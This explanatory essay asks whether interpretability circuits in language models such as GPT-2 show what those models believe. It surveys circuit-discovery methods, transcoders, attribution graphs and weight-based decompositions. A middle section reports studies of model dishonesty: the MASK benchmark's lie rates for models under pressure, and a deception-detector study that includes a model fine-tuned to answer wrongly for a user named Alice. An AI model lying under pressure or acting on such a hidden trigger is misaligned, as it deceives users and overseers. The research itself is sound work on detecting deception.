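# Reading a neural network's beliefs from its circuits

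## The claim that a circuit can show what a model believes

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Given the text "The official language of France is", GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "French". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such outputs by working out the computations inside the network. For factual prompts like this one, they have picked out circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that they claim produce the answer.

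Some of these researchers, and some philosophers who follow their work, think such findings bear on what a model knows or believes. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model outputs the right word. A parrot can say "French is the official language of France", and a phrasebook can contain the sentence, but neither believes anything about French. Looking inside the network might show that a model believes the sentence, or it might show only how the model produced the word "French".

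### How a transformer completes the sentence

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe its computation as a series of additions to a set of vectors, a vector being a list of numbers. The network first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head copies information into one token's vector from the vectors of the tokens before it, in proportions that the head computes afresh for each prompt. The MLP works on one token's vector at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple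 non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out some details, each layer does this:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here *h* is the vector for token *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and *f* is the output of its MLP. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final token's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

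In the example, the prediction comes from the residual stream at the last token, "is", which starts with no information about France. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so some of them have to bring in what the answer requires from "France" and "language". Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed this process in GPT-2 Medium. They applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there, and checked where "French" ranked among the possible next tokens. It reached first place after the MLP in layer 17, and its probability rose after that.

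Much of what follows depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the network's matrices. They are learned in training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular prompt, including everything in the residual stream. If GPT-2 contains information about French while it is completing a cake recipe, that information must be in the weights.

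Researchers usually write a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, official language, French). To test whether a model has stored the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model outputs the object.

### Words, propositions and beliefs

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "French is the official language of France" and "La langue officielle de la France est le français" express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) classes belief as a propositional attitude, along with desire and supposition. Someone can want it to rain, or suppose for the sake of argument that it will, without believing that it will. Chalmers adds that people hold most of their beliefs without thinking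 of them, even while asleep. In a neural network, he says, the weights would encode these standing beliefs, while activations would encode judgments made at the moment. Knowledge is traditionally analyzed as justified true belief. Many philosophers think this analysis is incomplete, but most still hold that knowledge requires belief, so a model that literally knew that French is the official language of France would also believe it.

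A fact triple is the researchers' notation, though it looks much like a proposition and is easily confused with one. The researchers observe that a certain token gets a high probability. When "French" tops the ranking after layer 17, a candidate for the next word has appeared in the residual stream. This is compatible with the network representing the whole proposition, but also with a simpler mechanism, such as a learned association that raises the probability of "French" whenever "France" and "language" occur together.

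The best-known study of where models store facts began from this worry. Its first version, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), reported two distinct sets of neurons and hypothesised that one corresponded to "knowing an abstract fact" and the other to "saying a concrete word". The revised version was retitled *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, but the project's web page kept the contrast and gives two tests for telling knowing from saying. The first is generalisation, which means that a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also give directions to Rome when someone asks how to visit it. The second is specificity, which means that the same model should not now place every other tourist attraction in Rome. Both tests are sensible, and a system that only repeated memorised sentences would fail the first, but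 passing them may not be enough to show belief.

### The argument

The case for reading a belief off a circuit has four premises.

1. When the model recalls a fact, an identifiable circuit produces the answer.
2. That circuit is specific to the fact.
3. Interventions on the network show that the model uses the circuit.
4. A part that carries a content and plays this causal role is a belief with that content.

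So the model believes the fact.

The first three premises are about networks, and experiments can support or undermine them. An intervention, as the third premise uses the term, is a deliberate change to the network's internals, such as deleting a connection and then checking whether the network still outputs "French". The fourth premise is philosophical, and no experiment on GPT-2 could establish it, because it is about what a state must be like to count as a belief, in a network or in anything else.

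There is a gap between the third premise and the fourth. The fourth requires a part that "carries a content", but neither the first nor the third shows that a circuit has any content. A circuit can produce an answer, and the model can depend on it, without the circuit being about France. The second premise provides most of the support for assigning content, because if a circuit handles this fact and no other, there is at least some reason to treat this fact as its content. The published circuits do not always fit that premise. Yao and colleagues define a knowledge circuit as the circuit for a single triple, but the circuits they test come from examples of a whole type of knowledge. Their circuit for "country language" has 329 connections and has to serve for every country in the set, so it looks more like a procedure for answering questions about languages than a belief about France.

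Even a circuit specific to France might not show that the model believes the proposition, since the same proposition could figure in a supposition or a piece of fiction. The fourth premise gets from content to belief only through the phrase "this causal role", so much depends on how demanding that role is. If the role is only to produce the right word when the prompt calls for it, a circuit can easily fill it, but it is hard to accept that filling it amounts to belief. If the role includes everything that a human belief about France does, such as guiding a choice of phrasebook, combining with other beliefs and giving way to contrary evidence, then recalling one word tests very little of it.

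### Who relies on it

Few authors state the whole argument. The four premises are a reconstruction from ideas in technical papers, a benchmark and some philosophy. Most authors who use one of these ideas would want to qualify another.

The technical papers mostly refer to knowledge rather than belief. Yao and colleagues write that a circuit, if it is an accurate representation of some part of a model's "knowledge storage", should be able to represent that knowledge on its own. They test this by running the circuit with the rest of the network disabled. On the traditional analysis, knowing something requires believing it, so their claim, read literally, implies that the model has beliefs. They probably don't mean it that literally, since "knowledge" in this literature often means only the information behind correct answers. Meng and colleagues do mention belief, though only in passing. After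 locating the computations that matter for a fact, they ask whether altering them can "edit a model's belief in a specific fact", but they do not say what would make it a belief.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, comes closest to setting out the argument. She observes that technical work on stored facts pays little attention to what it means to attribute knowledge to a model. For an answer, she draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which concerns rules that can't simply be read off a system but still describe the causal structures guiding its behaviour. She imagines two networks that both complete prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". In one, every such prompt passes through a single shared structure. The other has memorised each prompt separately. Changing the shared structure in the first network changes all its answers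 about the tower, while changing one memorised path in the second changes only one answer. On this account, only the first network has tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

Budding takes the editing results of Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence that real models resemble the first network, since a change to one statement of a fact carried over to paraphrases of it. This is close to the first three premises, but her version of the argument, the most careful one, stops before the conclusion. She notes that tacit knowledge may not be belief at all, because a system can have it without having the concepts involved, and because it tends to operate only in particular circumstances, whereas a belief is available for many purposes. She sets that dispute aside and claims only the causal and explanatory part.

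Causal tracing disrupts a model's processing of the subject of a sentence, then restores internal values a few at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. The philosopher Chalmers calls this method "clearly a form of propositional interpretability", his term for explaining a system through its propositional attitudes. But he also allows for generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, and in that sense a thermostat has goals and representations. So a reader can accept his description of causal tracing without accepting that GPT-2 believes anything in the ordinary sense.

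The argument has had its most practical use in measuring honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a test of whether models lie, which requires models to have beliefs. They write of "mounting evidence" that models do, and the work of Meng and colleagues is among the first they cite. In an appendix, they call that work particularly relevant and write that once a model encodes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it consistently recalls the fact and uses it across prompts. "Consistently" is too strong, since Chalmers points out that after an edit that moves the tower to Rome, a prompt beginning "Rome has a tower called" does not bring up the Eiffel Tower.

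Ren and colleagues' benchmark measures belief from a model's answers, not its circuits. They define a belief as the answer the model gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided that the answer stays consistent. They ask the same neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They justify the word "belief" by citing the fact-localisation work and other evidence, such as a network trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board. If the circuit argument failed, the procedure would stay the same, but its results would be harder to interpret.

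### Why the answer matters

Suppose a model tells a user that the official language of France is German. This could be an error, a joke, a line in a story the user asked for, or a lie. Whether it is a lie or an error depends on what the model believes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions, in which lying is making a false statement that one does not believe and deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief in someone else. A system without beliefs cannot lie under these definitions, and Ren and colleagues accept this consequence for their own test.

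The MASK Benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie when it contradicts the belief elicited from the model. Among the ten models in its table, the share of lies ranges from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs and, if anything, to be less honest. A test that only scored true statements would have made the larger models look more honest than they were, which is the reason to measure belief separately. But if the elicited answers are not beliefs, the percentages record how often a model answers differently in different contexts, and it is no longer clear that any of this is lying.

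Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, make a similar point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a deception detector requires some examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest, and labelling them requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. Smith and his co-authors think that such claims are difficult to make, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles them. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model probably answers by trained reflex, without intending to influence what Alice thinks. They also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be honest. This matters for the MASK benchmark, whose designers tried to exclude such prompts.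 Smith and colleagues note that the company xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework.

A sound circuit argument would help detect lies. If researchers could identify the part of a network that is its belief about the language of France, they could check that part while the model was answering "German". Williams and colleagues describe searching for mismatches between internal "beliefs" and outputs as a key strategy for detecting lies from a model's internals, though they also call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs. Counting any persistently misleading output as deception would make the word easier to apply, but it would remove the reason for looking inside the model, because the output and its effect on users would be enough to decide whether the model was deceptive.

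Even if the circuit argument fails, its conclusion could still be true. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour, so on their view, showing that a model has a belief doesn't require finding a circuit. Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a similar approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. From a model's outputs they infer a single hidden quantity, which they interpret as its degree of belief, and test whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that it predicts the responses of highly capable models well, and that its predictions are generally better the more capable the model is. Because their method uses only outputs, it cannot show whether anything inside the network corresponds to this quantity.

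## What a circuit is and how one is found

To say that a circuit produces the word "French", researchers have to divide the network into parts and work out which parts matter for that word. Different choices at either step can lead to different circuits.

### From image models to language models

Research on circuits began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first was that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations, such as one that responds to curved lines. The second was that features are connected by weights to form circuits, with a circuit defined as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different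 models.

One example from Olah and colleagues is a family of neurons that respond to curves. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, and its input comes mainly from earlier neurons that respond to lines and simpler curves. The strong positive weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. Once they understood how the network detected curves, Olah and colleagues set all the weights for detecting them by hand, and their version behaved much like the original. This test is hard to pass because it requires knowing how a part works as well as what happens without it.

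Other neurons were harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

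Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, applied the approach to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Since each layer only reads from the residual stream and adds to it, they could multiply the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer to get the direct connection between the two. They also split each attention head into two operations. One determines which tokens the head takes information from, or "attends" to, and the other determines what it copies. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

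Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLPs and called this a major weakness of their work. It is a large gap for anyone interested in facts, because much of the later research looks for stored facts in MLPs. They also pointed out that a transformer with no layers can complete a name from word-pair statistics alone. Multiplying its embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of which token tends to follow which, so the model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

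### The network as a graph

Researchers usually describe a language model as a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows called edges. The nodes are the input, the output, and components such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from a component to any later component that can receive its output. Because all components share the residual stream, a head in the first layer has edges to components in every later layer. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges.

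GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represented it as a graph with about 32,000 edges. The graph could have been coarser or finer, since a node can be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position, and all of these graphs describe the same computation correctly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note that their nodes are model components, whereas Olah and colleagues used features, which define a circuit more finely.

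This affects the argument's first premise, that an identifiable circuit produces the answer. Any such circuit is a subgraph of a graph that someone chose. If the nodes are attention heads and one head does several unrelated jobs, a circuit containing that head includes all of its jobs, even those that have nothing to do with France.

### Ablation and activation patching

Information can pass between two components joined by an edge, but this answer may not depend on that edge. To find out, researchers ablate the component or edge, meaning they replace its output with another value, and check how the prediction changes. Three kinds of replacement are common.

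Zero ablation simply sets a component's output to zero, but zero may be an unusual output for that component. Later components may depend on its average output as a kind of constant, and removing that constant can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If the set consists of "The official language of X is" for many countries, the average should still carry the information that the prompt is about a language, but not which country. If the set is random text, the average loses both. So someone who says that a head "matters" for the answer also has to say which set of prompts was used.

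Resample ablation takes the value from a different prompt, such as "The official language of Japan is". Conmy and colleagues prefer it because zeros and averages can push a network into states that no real prompt would produce. But a value from the Japan prompt can add information about Japan as well as remove information about France, and either change could lower the probability of "French".

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two prompts and copy some of the internal values from one run into the other. Resample ablation copies values from the run on the altered prompt into the run on the original, and causal tracing copies them in the opposite direction. The two directions can give different results. If two heads both supply the information that the country is France, ablating just one may change nothing, while restoring just one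 may be enough to bring back "French".

Wang and colleagues refined patching with a method called path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections. A head can affect the prediction directly, by writing to the residual stream just before the output, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Path patching measures these two effects separately instead of combining them as ordinary patching does.

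### Removing edges automatically

In the usual workflow, as Conmy and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure of success, then choose the nodes, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Testing thousands of edges by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching.

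1. Run the model on a corrupted version of each prompt and store every activation.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and start at the output.
3. Take one of the edges entering the current node, replace its value with the stored one, and measure how much the prediction changes.
4. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.
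5. When all the edges into that node have had their turn, move to the next node, and continue until no nodes are left.

When only one answer matters, a simple score for an edge is the drop in the log probability of that answer:

$$S = \log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{ablated}}$$

Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.60, and ablating an edge lowers it to 0.45. With natural logarithms, the score S is −0.51 − (−0.80), or about 0.29. At a threshold of 0.01, the edge stays in the circuit. If ablating another edge lowers the probability only to 0.597, S is about 0.005 and that edge is removed. S depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.04 to 0.03 also scores 0.29, though the word was unlikely even before the ablation.

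ACDC itself normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes every possible next token into account. For each token it computes the same kind of log ratio, then averages the ratios, weighting each by the full model's probability for that token:

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t p_G(t)\,\log\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

Here *G* is the full graph and *H* is what remains of it. The algorithm removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than the threshold. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, lists KL divergence as the most common choice and task-specific measures as the alternative.

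Each test compares the graph before and after one removal, so small losses can add up. If removing each of a hundred edges worsened the simpler score by 0.009, every loss would fall below a threshold of 0.01, but together the removals would lower the probability of "French" from 0.60 to about 0.24. The order of the tests can also matter when two edges carry the same information. The algorithm can remove the first without loss but then has to keep the second, so reversing the order would give a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order affected their results.

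In one test, Conmy and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This shows that ACDC agrees with human researchers, who could have missed something. A stricter test used two tiny transformers that run a known algorithm. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros instead. Conmy and colleagues could tell which setting was right because they already knew the algorithm, but nobody knows the algorithm in advance for a circuit such as the one for the language of France.

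### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has become a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other.

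They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time and gave it an average probability of 49 per cent. Their main measure was the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's before the softmax. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

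"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to find the attention heads in GPT-2 small that directly changed the difference in logits between the correct name and the other name in the sentence. It then found the heads that influenced those heads, and continued backward through the model. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | What the heads do in the example |
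|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Pass on the same position, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Make the name movers attend less to "John", the subject |
| Name mover | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
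| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

They also tested what individual heads do. To check that name movers copy names, they fed each one a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. To make sure they had not missed any name movers, they disabled all the known ones at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks with backups.

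They defined three criteria to evaluate the whole circuit. *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the full model, and *C* is the circuit, which is run with all the heads outside it mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. If a model had two identical circuits that could each do the task, one alone would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation. The test for completeness removes the same set of nodes *K* from the circuit and from the model, and checks that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small for every *K*. Wang and colleagues could not try every set. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when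 they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score.

**Minimality** requires every node to contribute to the circuit's output. A node passes if, after some set of other nodes is removed, removing that node as well noticeably changes the output. All of the nodes passed, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

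The circuit was faithful and minimal, but it failed the hardest completeness test. Wang and colleagues also showed that faithfulness alone can be misleading. They tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1, less than that of their own circuit, even though it was clearly less complete.

The 87 per cent also depends on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task when every MLP after the first layer was disabled. They averaged the ablated heads' outputs over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so those heads still carried the information that a name should come next. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" better than they explain why it outputs a name at all.

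The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the prompt, GPT-2 Small rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent without it. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

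Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token and partly because there is much existing work on the circuit to compare with. But the task is a poor model for the recall of facts, because the answer is in the prompt and the circuit copies it from there. GPT-2 Small has no stored information about this Mary, and the same heads would handle any two names. The prompt "The official language of France is" doesn't contain the word "French", so the model has to get it from its weights. The indirect-object circuit is good evidence that circuit analysis can explain a behaviour, but it doesn't support the second premise, that a circuit can be specific to a fact.

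### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to say what any of them represents. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a vector *h* from inside the model, rewrites it as a long list of feature activations *z*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from the list:

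$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the vector badly and for using many features at once. The list can be much longer than the original vector, but on any one text nearly all of its entries are zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. According to Anthropic's collection of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, this method extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023.

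A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not the computation that leads from one state to the next. A transcoder comes closer to describing that computation because it learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, again with few features active at a time. Researchers can then substitute it for the MLP and trace how its features affect one another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their method at Anthropic on cross-layer transcoders. A feature in one of these reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

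$$z^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{l}h^{l}), \qquad \hat{f}^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second equation estimates the MLP output at layer *l* by adding up the contributions of features in that layer and all earlier ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, their largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions had a normalised error of about 22 per cent.

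### Attribution graphs

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original but is a different model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed. The result reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of the corrections and only for that prompt.

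With these parts frozen, the effects of one feature on another become linear. The edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the weight between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The incoming edges add up to the feature's total input, which has to exceed a threshold for the feature to be active. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method cannot trace what caused them. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. With their default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes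 and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter, and then to features that promote "DAG". The researchers simplify such graphs by hand, grouping features with related meanings into labelled "supernodes". The diagrams in their papers therefore partly reflect their judgement about which features belong together.

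An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a feature's direction in the original and check whether the effects match those in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a correlation of 0.72. The two models also responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew much larger over the following layers.

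Their completeness and faithfulness measures differ from those of Wang and colleagues. An attribution graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. Mechanistic faithfulness, as Ameisen and colleagues use the term, means that the replacement responds to interventions as the original does. Wang and colleagues instead measured faithfulness by running a circuit with the rest of the network ablated, and some other papers call that measure completeness. A high completeness or faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

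The biggest limitation comes from freezing attention. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues tried a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the right answer, 1945, was option B. The graph traced the model's "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but it left out how the model picked 1945 over the other dates, the only step that required knowing when the war ended.

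Error nodes can also hide most of the computation, as they did for a request to write malware in scrambled spelling. Features may also be too narrow. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoders grew. A researcher looking for the model's single representation of a concept might find a dozen partial ones, without knowing whether the model or the transcoder had split the concept up.

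Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the recall of facts, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also report that the published examples are successes, so these graphs can't be taken as typical, and that even these circuits capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs on models with public weights, so other researchers can now try the method.

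### Components made of weights

In an attribution graph, the features belong to a substitute for the model. More recent work looks for components in the model's own weights.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI that would be easier to interpret. Throughout training they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained. A node in their circuits is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one non-zero weight. The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary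 models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a quotation in Python has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another tells single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing a task's nodes while keeping the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would cause errors, and found such errors even in ordinary models of similar ability.

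*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But researchers have to train these models specially, at great expense, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues have had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but the sparse model is then another substitute for the model being studied.

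Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary trained network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few pieces needed for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Early versions were practical only for very small models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a stronger version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

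The 2026 method breaks each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction *v* and adds a proportional amount of *u* to the output. Training looks for a set of pieces most of which are unnecessary on any given input. It then tests this by ablating the unnecessary ones, fully or partly, in the combinations that do the most damage. If the output is preserved, the remaining pieces are enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by ablating everything outside their circuit at once, which is a weaker test because damage from one ablation can cancel damage from another. Bushnaq and colleagues use the word in another sense when they call their stricter standard mechanistic faithfulness.

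In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, and many of the pieces have recognisable functions. If the same is true of GPT-2 Small, the boundaries of a circuit made of whole heads are in the wrong places, even when the circuit passes its tests. Working with weights also matters for the question of belief, because on Chalmers's account a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights, and an attribution graph lists only the features that are active on one prompt. A piece of a weight matrix is present whatever the prompt, so it is at least the right kind of thing to be a standing belief.

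The circuits that the 2026 paper describes in detail are for choosing gendered pronouns and closing brackets, not recalling facts. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, as a first demonstration that they could change the model in predictable ways. They consider pieces that meet all their requirements strong candidates for a network's real mechanisms. They note in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist at all in networks larger than toy models.

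## Facts located in particular neurons and layers

Researchers were looking for facts inside language models before most circuit methods for these models existed. They began with the simpler idea that each fact has its own place in the network, but most of the early evidence for this has turned out to support a weaker claim. If a few neurons handled the official language of France and nothing else, it would be easy to defend the argument's second premise, that the part producing the answer is specific to the fact.

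### The MLP as a key-value memory

The idea grew out of a closer look at the MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constants, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here *x* is the token's vector, *k* is a neuron's row in the first matrix (its key), and *v* is the same neuron's row in the second matrix (its value). The better *x* matches the key, the more of the value the MLP adds to the residual stream. A key-value memory works in much the same way, since a query retrieves the values stored with the keys it resembles. For example, a neuron's key might match "official language of France" and its value might raise the score of "French".

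The formula holds for any MLP, even one with random weights, so it can't show that the keys and values mean anything. To find out whether they do, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes.

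Geva and colleagues then multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token. They compared this token with the one that came next in the text that best matched the key. In the lower ten layers the two were almost never the same. In the upper layers they were the same for at most 3.5 per cent of neurons, though that is thousands of times more often than chance.

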